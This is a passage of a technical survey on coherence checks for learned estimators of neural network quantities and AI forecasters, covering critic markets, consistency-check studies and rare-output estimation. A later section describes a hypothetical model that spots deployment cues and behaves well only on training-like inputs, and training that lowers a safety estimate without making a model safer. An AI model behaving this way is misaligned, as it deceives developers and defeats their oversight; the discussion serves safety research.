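The consistency losses of the previous section are the profits of traders with a fixed strategy. If g returns 0.5 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.9 for X + Y, the gap between 0.9 and the sum of the first two values is 0.2. A critic that trades a number of shares equal to the gap makes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the linearity penalty. Learned critics extend this by searching for gaps that nobody wrote a penalty for.

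Projection also appears as a special case. Suppose the same critic's orders move the prices directly, with each price changing by a third of the order. The prices become 0.567, 0.267 and 0.833, which satisfy linearity and match the result of projection. The full-sized step in MarketMaker's rule would overshoot to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, leaving a gap twice as large in the opposite direction. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but repeated steps may never reach them, so a practical version would need small steps or a search.

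When a computation settles a quantity Y itself, the critics' profits also measure accuracy. If a critic buys c shares, where c depends on the network's weights, its average profit is

E_D[(Y − g)·c].

This expression defines c-accuracy. The estimator g is c-accurate if neither this critic nor one that always takes the opposite side can make money on average. An estimator is therefore multiaccurate for a set of critics if none of them can make money on average by betting on either side, at least over the distribution of settled bets. If c² averages 0.25 and the critic earns an average of 0.05 per network, adding the right multiple of c to g would lower the mean squared error by 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01.

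These guarantees are much weaker than those of logical induction. The critics may fail to profit only because they are too weak, since there are only a few and training may not find their best strategies. The estimator could also learn which kinds of bet get settled by computation and become coherent only on those. Randomly choosing which bets to settle, after g has posted its prices, would make this harder, but some questions would still take too much computation to settle. On those, the market can enforce relations between prices without correcting their overall level.

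Rare outputs cause a further problem, because a critic's budget limits how much it can bet against a probability that is too high. Suppose g prices an event at 4 × 10⁻⁷ when its true probability is 10⁻⁹. A critic that sells a contract on this probability gains about 4 × 10⁻⁷, but without a proven bound it must set aside nearly 1 in case the probability turns out to be 1. If a verifier proves that the probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, the critic can lose at most 10⁻⁷, and the same budget supports a position nearly ten million times larger. A loose bound can therefore help correct a price that already satisfies it, whereas clipping to the bound would leave that price unchanged. The critic still profits only if some later computation settles the probability or tightens the bound.

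### Track records and arguments

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways of reasoning about twin primes. One is to observe many of them and infer that there are probably infinitely many, and the other is to find a reason why there should be infinitely many, unless some overlooked structure changes the answer. Their heuristic estimator is meant to formalise the second kind of reasoning, so its estimates depend on the arguments it is given. This leads to the objection that logical induction relies on a method because of its past success and does not evaluate the argument in hand.

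An analogy from Garrabrant and colleagues illustrates the objection. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan often stated results without proof, and G. H. Hardy tried to verify them. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one, even if it was far beyond his ability to prove. That trust rests on Ramanujan's record, so it would be the same if the next claim came with a bad argument or with none.

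Even a long record of winning bets may contain little evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π makes all the sentences in a cluster true or all of them false. The right price for each sentence is 0.5 until someone can compute the digit, but a trader that always buys may win a billion times in a row because of one digit. Networks from the same training run could produce similar streaks if they share a feature that happens to suit one critic's method.

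Settling bets by proof answers the objection when the argument is a proof. A proof rules out every world in which its conclusion is false, regardless of who found it or their track record. A logical inductor may take a long time to respond, but a practical design could impose the proven fact immediately by projection.

Heuristic arguments are harder to accommodate. In the earlier example of a circuit with two AND gates, treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64. If someone then points out that the gates share an input, a heuristic estimator should take this into account immediately. A logical inductor has no separate input for arguments, but one can condition its prices on a sentence, such as one stating that a calculation which tracks the shared input returns 2/8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditioned prices still form a logical inductor. But how far the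 price of the circuit's output moves depends on how much influence belongs to traders that respond to such calculations, and traders gain influence by winning earlier bets, which are settled by proofs.

The objection is weaker against the individual traders. A trader can run covariance propagation, for example, and derive its estimate from the network's weights. Only the choice between traders depends on past results. That choice can still be wrong when a method succeeded because of a property that the new network lacks. Covariance propagation might do well on thousands of wide random networks and then be applied to a trained network with mirrored units, like the earlier example where it returned 0.434 instead of 0.399. The calculation itself gives a reason to distrust this estimate, because the method assumes small covariances and the covariance here is large. A critic could learn to bet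 against covariance propagation in such cases, but it would have gained little influence unless the market had already settled similar ones.

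## Consistency checks on AI forecasters

A *consistency check* asks an estimator logically related questions and measures how far its answers conflict. These checks are fixed versions of the critics' bets, and since 2023 researchers have run them on chess engines and language models whose individual answers they could not grade. The experiments involve forecasts and judgements, so their results apply to neural network quantities only by analogy. They are still the largest body of measurements on how incoherent learned estimators are, and on whether the incoherent ones are also less accurate.

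### Chess, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays chess better than any human. It combines a neural network with search and values a position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling rights does not change the game, so it should not change the value. In a test on 200,000 random positions, the value shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, playing the engine's recommended move cut its estimated chance of winning from 68 per cent to zero.

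Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest discrepancies, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, but fewer small ones. The failure rate on random positions was therefore a poor guide to how many serious failures a deliberate search could find.

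Fluri and colleagues then put 380 questions about the future, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the share of cases with a strong violation. For the last row, they used a modified prompt instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both.

| Model | Opposite questions | Paraphrases | Order over time | Bayes' rule |
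|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted with the opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | not tested | 68.6% |

The order-over-time check used quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. The Bayes' rule column looks worst partly because of its scale. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the rule, so a gap of 0.04 counted as strong, whereas the probabilities for two opposite questions had to miss a total of 1 by 0.2. The last row is more informative because it shows that the prompt nearly eliminated strong violations on the check it was written for but did not help on the other two.

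The third test concerned legal decisions. One model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7 per cent of the others. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. They attribute this fairly low rate, 5 per cent, to the small number of facts in each case, which lets a model follow a simple rule, though such a rule can be consistent and still legally wrong.

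### Two scales for ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced the separate scales with two measures that work for any check. They also automated question writing, starting with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. GPT-4o then combined these into new questions. For example, it combined "Will the United States pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028?" and "Will Canada implement a national AI policy before 2028?" into a question asking whether both will happen. To avoid absurd combinations, they had a language model score 2,000 candidate pairs for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. A further model call rejected combinations that did not have the intended logical form.

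Their *arbitrage metric* is the profit that a trader can guarantee against a market maker who starts from the forecaster's probabilities. The trader may move the price of an event from F to p. If the event occurs, this earns log p − log F, and if not, it earns log(1 − p) − log(1 − F). The metric V is the largest total that the trader can secure in every possible outcome:

V = max over new prices p of [min over outcomes of Σᵢ (score of pᵢ − score of Fᵢ)],

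where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

Take the estimator that gives 0.6 both to an event and to its opposite. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. Whichever event occurs, the trader earns log(0.5/0.6) on it and log(0.5/0.4) on the other, for a total of 0.041. For an event A and its opposite, the general formula is

V = −2·log[√(F(A)·(1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A))·F(not A))].

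Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a failed check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the logarithm penalises disagreement more heavily near 0 and 1.

The *frequentist metric* asks whether sampling noise could explain a violation. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world n times for each question and reports how often the event occurred. For opposite events, it divides the violation by the noise to be expected:

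v = |F(A) + F(not A) − 1| / √(F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(not A)(1 − F(not A)) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A check fails if v exceeds 2.58/√n, which would happen about 1 per cent of the time for a sampling forecaster. With n = 400, the threshold is 0.129. The pair 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.288, so it fails.

### Violations and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested up to 15 forecasters, built from eight language models with and without written reasoning. They compared each forecaster's violations with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). They left out forecasters that scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

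| Check and required relation | Market questions: arbitrage | Market questions: frequentist | News questions: arbitrage | News questions: frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase: F(A) = F(B) if A and B are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence: F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| And-or: F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
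| And: F(A and B) is at most F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Or: F(A or B) is at least F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| But: F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conditional: F(A)·F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional: the same for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
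| Expected evidence: F(A) = F(A given B)·F(B) + F(A given not B)·(1 − F(B)) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks are the only ones with correlations above 0.65 in every column. The correlation for negation, the most obvious check, changes sign between the two sets of questions. With at most 15 forecasters, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

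Some of the correlation arises because better language models do better at most tasks. To gauge how much, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined arbitrage metric. The frequentist metric correlated with the Brier scores clearly more strongly than MMLU did.

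Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on 900 questions about events before 2028, on which nobody can measure forecasters' accuracy yet. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it failed 49 per cent of the negation checks and 66 per cent of the conditional checks.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

The arbitrage calculation yields the trader's final prices, which are coherent, as well as the profit. *ArbitrageForecaster*, also from Paleka and colleagues, uses these prices as improved forecasts. To answer a question, it generates related questions and gets a forecast for each from an ordinary forecaster. It then finds the trader's prices and returns the one for the original question. This amounts to projection under the logarithmic score. For two equivalent questions, the price is the average of the two forecasts in log-odds, log(F/(1 − F)), so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 both become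 0.555.

The repaired forecasts can still be incoherent, because the repair uses a different set of related questions for each question. Suppose the base forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repair averages the first two for the original question and the last two for the paraphrase, returning about 0.55 and 0.65. Repeating the repair on its own output narrows the gap. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the repetition converges to forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, the violation goes to zero.

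Repetition is expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and repeating them to depth r takes 49ʳ. Even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, Paleka and colleagues put the price at about 2 cents per question at depth 1 and 2,500 dollars at depth 4. They therefore tried only a few checks. These are their results on the news questions, with violations in arbitrage profit and lower numbers better throughout:

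| Repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | Expected evidence | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, depth 4 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, depth 4 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, depth 4 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
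| Expected evidence, four times in sequence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the check it targeted. But repairing forecasts to satisfy the negation check doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing them to satisfy the expected evidence check reduced violations on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had expected these improvements because each such repair uses a new related question to adjust the forecast. They consider the evidence unclear, however, and do not claim a reliable gain in accuracy.

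The loss of accuracy is consistent with the guarantee for projection, because the guarantee covers the total score over all the related questions and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of the answers. Suppose the base forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, and the event occurs. The repair changes the forecasts to 0.62 and 0.38. The total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the squared error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.14. If a forecaster is worse at negated questions than at plain ones, repairs of this kind will tend to make its answers to the plain ones less accurate.

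### Frontier models

According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the best current agents rarely fail the simple checks. FutureSearch tested nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each agent spent several minutes on each forecast and could consult only a frozen copy of the web from before the event.

FutureSearch looks for forecasts that conflict without breaking any law of probability. Suppose an agent gives 8 per cent to a Russian invasion of some European country other than Ukraine and 7 per cent to an invasion of Austria. These forecasts pass the consequence check because the narrower event has the lower probability. But they imply an implausibly high 7 in 8 chance that, if Russia invades any such country, it invades Austria. A reviewing model finds such conflicts across an agent's forecasts and adjusts the numbers. FutureSearch measures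 inconsistency by the size of the adjustments, which ranged from 0.96 percentage points per question for an agent built on Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5. The Opus agent was also the most accurate of the nine agents tested, and the Sonnet agent was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

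The adjustments improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. This is a better record than ArbitrageForecaster's, but the adjustments also depend on the reviewing model's own estimates of what is plausible. An agent whose forecasts are already close to a good reviewer's needs little adjustment, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with a second competent forecaster. FutureSearch considers consistency the best signal available for forecasts over decades, but this is an extrapolation from questions that resolve within weeks or months.

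Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, kept to the laws of probability but tested all their consequences at once. (A *Dutch book* is another name for an arbitrage.) Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses stakes bᵢ, negative for a sale, whose sizes add up to at most 1. The measure of incoherence is the guaranteed profit

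max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ·(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly unless the list of outcomes is very long. The profit equals the distance to coherence, meaning the smallest number d such that moving each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. For 0.6 and 0.6, the trader sells half a ticket on each event and makes 0.1, and lowering both probabilities by 0.1 makes them coherent.

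Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "in one of the middle two", and each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two middle ranges but 0.8167 to their union. Betting a third of a unit on each of these three probabilities yields a sure profit of 0.011.

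Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, the profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The profit distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, while the Brier score distinguished only 32. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

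These results are compatible with FutureSearch's claim about simple checks. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for opposite events, which barely fail Paleka and colleagues' test, would give a profit of 0.05. That is 24 times the average profit for GPT-OSS-120B, so its typical violations would be too small to fail the test.

Coherence also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and mentioning that this person's "gut" put the probability at around 70 per cent had one of the largest effects. Averaging five answers hardly helped, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95 per cent of cases. But when the model received all 14 events in one query, the incoherence fell to about the level of rounding error. A model can evidently make a list of numbers add up when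 it sees the whole list, so asking each question separately is a stricter check.

Correlations across models do not show that a violation identifies which forecast is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the relation used in the expected evidence check. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent violations were specific to particular items, did not depend on how long the model reasoned, and indicated error relative to the truth.

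### Training forecasters to be consistent

Training for accuracy alone makes forecasters somewhat more consistent, but unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on about 54,000 questions. The reward scored forecasts only against what happened. On the checks of Paleka and colleagues, average arbitrage profit fell by 15 per cent. It fell by 75 per cent on the "and" check and by 18 per cent on expected evidence, but rose by 46 per cent on negation.

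In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit from the linear program as a training penalty. The penalty can be computed without knowing the outcomes, and it is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent. If the best bet is unique, the derivative of the penalty with respect to each probability is minus the trader's stake in that event. In the stock example, training would therefore raise the forecasts for the two middle ranges, lower the forecast for their union, and leave the other eleven alone until the best bet changed.

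Andrews also describes earlier work on training for consistency. Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed consistency-based rewards for forecasters. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's predictions form a martingale, the counterpart of iterated estimation. They found violations and reduced them by fine-tuning on a self-consistency loss.

A forecaster can satisfy a consistency reward without learning anything, as a model can with any consistency loss. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The linear program would catch it in the stock example, because four exclusive ranges cannot each have probability 0.5. But a forecaster that gives every range 0.25 on every day, and adds these probabilities for larger events, is coherent and has learned nothing about any stock. Paleka and colleagues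 suggest training against an adversary that looks for checks the forecaster will fail. This would uncover more violations, but it would not expose the 0.25 forecaster, which has none.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes closer to neural network quantities. It trains language models to simulate flips of 100 named coins with different biases and to state each coin's bias. The probability that the model writes "heads" for a given coin is a neural network quantity, because it depends on the model's weights and the prompt, and the stated bias is the model's estimate of it. The reward is the log probability of the simulated flips under the stated bias. If a run contains 7 heads in 10 flips, a stated bias of 0.7 gives a reward of −6.1, and 0.5 gives −6.9. Because the stated bias is compared with sampled behaviour, this reward does not have the usual trivial solution, but it also could not teach a model to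 estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare to appear in a sample.

### Checks for neural network quantities

Most of the forecasting checks have a direct counterpart for an estimator g of neural network quantities. These counterparts are proposals, and no experiment has tested them.

| Forecasting check | Counterpart for a network | Required relation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The output exceeds 3, or it does not | The probabilities add up to 1 |
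| Consequence | The output exceeds 5, or it exceeds 3 | The first probability is no larger than the second |
| Paraphrase | The same network with rotated inputs | Equal expected outputs |
| And-or | A network split into two parts | The expected outputs of the parts add up to the whole |
| Expected evidence | An input distribution split into cases | The weighted average over the cases equals the whole |

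The paraphrase check resembles turning the chessboard. A standard Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so rotating the inputs leaves the expected output unchanged. The check multiplies the first weight matrix by a rotation matrix, and the estimator must give the same answer even though every entry of the matrix may have changed.

To split a network whose last hidden layer has, say, 256 units, we make two copies and set the outgoing weights of the first 128 units to zero in one copy and those of the remaining 128 to zero in the other. The outputs of the two copies add up to the original output on every input, so their averages must add up to the original average. This check is uninformative if g is linear at the output by construction, as cumulant propagation is.

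Splitting the input distribution seems to require an estimator that accepts restricted distributions, but a small change to the network avoids this. Let M₊ be the network that first replaces the input coordinate x₁ by |x₁|, and let M₋ be the one that replaces it by −|x₁|. ReLU units can do both, because |x₁| = relu(x₁) + relu(−x₁) and any other coordinate passes through unchanged as relu(x) − relu(−x). The first coordinate is positive exactly half of the time, so

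g(M) = ½·g(M₊) + ½·g(M₋).

If M returns relu(x₁), the three true values are 0.399, 0.798 and 0. Unlike in the expected evidence check, the probabilities of the cases are known exactly, so a violation must come from one of the three estimates of expected output. The extra layer may make M₊ and M₋ unlike the networks g was trained on, so the check may also test g outside its training distribution.

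All these relations hold mathematically, which avoids two difficulties in earlier work. Paleka and colleagues needed a language model to confirm that one question negated another, and Fluri and colleagues worried that some of their paraphrases might describe different events. Repairs also need less computation here because each of the 49 queries is a single run of an estimator, although a repair at depth 4 would still take nearly six million queries.

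The metrics need adjusting for rare outputs. Suppose g gives an event probability 10⁻⁶ in one network and 10⁻⁹ in an equivalent network. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the arbitrage metric is only about 10⁻⁶, far below the threshold of 0.01. The frequentist metric also fails to detect the conflict, because 400 samples are too few to distinguish these probabilities. Without the added 0.001, it would detect the difference only if n were about seven million. Comparing the logarithms of the two estimates reveals the conflict.

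The biggest difference from forecasting is that many neural network quantities can be measured. A forecaster is scored on single events that either happen or don't, and each outcome gives little information about whether the forecast probability was right. Suppose the right probability is 0.30 for every question in a long list, one forecaster always answers 0.30, and another always answers 0.35. The expected difference in their Brier scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,300 resolved questions. If the event is instead an output of a network, about 2,100 runs measure its probability to within 0.01, which is enough to tell which estimate is better for that single network.

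A designer can find out which checks are informative before relying on them by testing them on networks where sampling is practical. The designer would record the size of each violation alongside the true error, then keep the checks whose violations predict both which of an estimator's answers have larger errors and which estimators are less accurate. The results of Paleka and colleagues suggest starting with the conditional check. For a network, the probability that an output is above 3, times the probability that it is above 5 given that it is above 3, must equal the probability that it is above 5. This check requires an estimator that accepts conditional questions. A check that splits the inputs into cases does not require one, but it corresponds to the expected evidence check, which was a less reliable guide to accuracy.

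Some rare outputs have known probabilities. If a network's inputs are Gaussian, the input to a single first-layer unit is more than six standard deviations above its mean with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rotating the inputs, rescaling units and adding redundant ReLUs can disguise such a network without changing that probability. Running an estimator on the disguised versions would measure both how much its answers differ from each other and how far each is from the true probability.

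## Whether coherence makes a learned estimator trustworthy on a new network

Testing an estimator on networks whose true values are known can show how well it does on networks of that kind. When nobody can measure a new network's true values, consistency checks may be the only evidence, but an estimator can pass many of them and still be badly wrong.

### A coherent estimator that is wrong

Suppose we fix one input x₀ in advance and estimate the average output of any network f as f(x₀). Like any average over a shared set of inputs, this estimate is linear in f, exact when f is constant, and within any bound that f satisfies on all inputs. Two networks that compute the same function always get the same estimate, and few learned estimators are guaranteed to have this property.

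Three ReLU units are enough to defeat it. For a single input x and a small width δ, the function

[relu(x + δ) − 2·relu(x) + relu(x − δ)]/δ

is a spike that reaches 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at a distance of δ on either side. With x₀ = 0 and δ = 0.001, the estimate is 1, while the true average over a standard Gaussian input is about 0.0004. Multiplying the output by a million makes the error a million times larger, and the estimator still satisfies all the constraints above.

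Averaging over a fixed set of 100 inputs is no safer. A network with 300 units can have a spike at each of those inputs. If each spike has a width of 10⁻⁶, the estimate is at least 1 and the true average is below 0.00004. Fresh random inputs would reveal the error, because the chance that any of 100 new draws lands on a spike is less than 1 per cent.

### Constraints that involve the input distribution

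Linearity and bounds that hold on every input remain valid under any input distribution, so checking them can't show that an estimator is using the wrong distribution. For networks that take n bits as input, the estimators that are linear, exact on constants and nonnegative whenever the network's output is nonnegative are exactly the weighted averages of the network's output over the inputs. The weight on each input is the estimate for the function that equals 1 on that input and 0 elsewhere. The constraints therefore permit an estimator that puts all its weight on one fixed input x₀ and returns f(x₀) for every network f.

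Constraints that involve the input distribution are more demanding. If f is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), and x and −x are equally likely, then the average of f(x) equals its own negative and must be zero. Two ReLU units can compute the odd function f(x) = x as relu(x) − relu(−x). With x₀ = 2, the estimate of its average is 2, so we know the estimator is wrong without measuring anything. Choosing x₀ = 0 avoids this violation, but then the estimate for relu(x) is 0, while the exact formula gives 0.399.

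Averaging f(2) and f(−2) satisfies the constraint for every odd network, but the new estimator fails on a network with spikes at both points just as easily as the old one failed on a network with one spike. The same problem arises when the inputs are strings of n bits. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping one of them on every input must leave the average unchanged. Satisfying this constraint takes two inputs for one bit, 1,024 for ten bits, and every possible input for all n bits. In that last case, the estimator weights all inputs equally and its estimate is exact.

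A full set of constraints can therefore determine the answer. But only an estimator that computes exact averages satisfies all of them on all circuits, and computing those averages is #P-hard. Unless #P-hard problems can be solved quickly, every fast estimator violates some constraints on some circuits. An estimator that passes a limited list of checks can still have errors as large as those of f(x₀).

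### Networks that training has shaped to look good

Like f(x₀), learned estimators extrapolate from observed cases to unobserved ones, though they are much less crude. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls this *inductive* reasoning. *Deductive* reasoning instead derives an object's properties from its definition. Wu points out that making a sampling method deterministic does not make it deductive, because it still assumes that unseen inputs resemble the seen ones.

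A learned estimator has to generalise from some networks to others, whereas sampling only generalises across inputs to the same network. If three million fresh random inputs from a distribution produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on that distribution is below one in a million, however the network was trained. A learned estimator has a comparable guarantee only if the new network is drawn at random from the same population as the networks used to fit and test the estimator.

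The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that this assumption is least safe in the case that matters most, a model's own weights, because gradient descent has heavily optimised them to make the model look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the outside world in this way, so ARC is willing to learn from samples how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, but it wants to derive the model's response to those requests from the weights.

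Wu describes a model that searches its input for signs that it has been deployed, such as the dates on newspaper headlines, and behaves well whenever the input could plausibly have come from training. Suppose such a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, and developers label it with the misbehaviour rate they observe over 65,536 runs. The label will almost certainly be zero, the same as for a harmless network, so an estimator fitted to such labels learns to return zero for both. Coherence constraints do not correct this error, because assigning probability 0 to misbehaviour and 1 to good behaviour is coherent.

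The danger grows if developers use the estimate as a training target. ARC hopes eventually to train models until their estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low. Gradient descent can lower that estimate by making the network safer, or by moving its weights to a region where the estimate is too low. A learned estimator is likely to have many such regions, because it wasn't trained on networks optimised against it.

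ARC's rule against generalising from observed behaviour also applies to the parts of a network. If two units are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated on the rest. It must break the calculation into simple pieces whose errors have no known reason to point in the same direction. ARC concedes that the estimate could be terrible if its presumptions are false, but claims that there would then be an argument showing the error.

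### Learned compliance and compliance by design

Min and Azizan's curve-fitting test suggests that a consistency penalty gives no special protection on unfamiliar networks. The consistency penalty and the penalty for inaccurate estimates adjust the same parameters, each using a limited set of examples. Mishra and colleagues had better results far from their labelled data, but they applied the consistency penalty to unlabelled data from the new region and knew one side of the equation exactly.

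Anyone can measure compliance on the new network itself, which is a practical advantage over accuracy. But a small violation there is weak evidence that the estimator is accurate, especially if developers trained it on the same checks. Contrast-consistent search, for example, has produced probes that satisfied a consistency loss while detecting an irrelevant word. Among forecasters, consistency correlates with accuracy, but that correlation may weaken once developers train forecasters to pass the consistency tests.

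Compliance by design works differently, as the constraint on odd functions shows. Let M′ be the network M with the signs of its first-layer weights reversed, so that M′(x) = M(−x). For symmetric inputs, M and M′ have the same average output. Given any learned estimator g, we can use

½·g(M) + ½·g(M′)

as the estimate for both, which makes the two estimates equal for every network.

Suppose that M contains two copies of a smaller network N and computes N(x) − N(−x), which is odd. Reversing the first-layer signs swaps the roles of the two copies, so M′ is M with its final weights negated, apart from the numbering of the units. If g does not depend on the numbering and is linear in the final weights, then g(M′) = −g(M), and the combined estimate is exactly zero. This holds for every network of this form, including those trained in unusual ways.

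The guarantee depends on that form. If training leaves the units in one copy scaled differently from those in the other, M is still odd, but swapping the copies no longer just renumbers the units. The estimate may then be nonzero unless g is also unaffected by such scaling. Designers can guarantee compliance only for structures they anticipated, while a penalty may also improve compliance on structures in the training set that nobody described. Neither method gives the average output of a network that isn't odd.

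### Evidence from rare outputs

Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments, which Wu's thesis also presents, compared two approaches to estimating the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the target output more common than the original distribution p does, and counts each input that produces the output as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, suppose that only one input produces the output, and that it has probability 10⁻⁹ under p and 10⁻² under q. It appears about ten times in 1,000 draws from q, and each appearance counts as 10⁻⁷, so the average over all the draws is about 10⁻⁹.

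One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. Another changes one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to sampled activations or scores and calculates how much of that distribution produces the target, without searching for a triggering input. This group includes the method that recombines two uncorrelated parts of the activations, and a simpler one that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

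Wu reports results for eight kinds of input, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish text. Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than the recombination method, which was more accurate than the Gaussian one. The Gaussian method barely beat the best constant estimate, which is used here in place of plain sampling because plain sampling would almost never produce these tokens. Of the two versions of importance sampling, the one that treats tokens separately did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones.

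These scores depended on a learned correction. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is infinite when the estimate is zero. They therefore transformed each method's estimates with a formula whose coefficients they fitted to tokens with known probabilities, and they tested it on tokens left out of the fit. Anyone estimating the probability of an unprecedented failure would have no such list of known answers.

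*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison without this correction, using a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned exactly zero. The recombination method overestimated, most severely for the rarest tokens.

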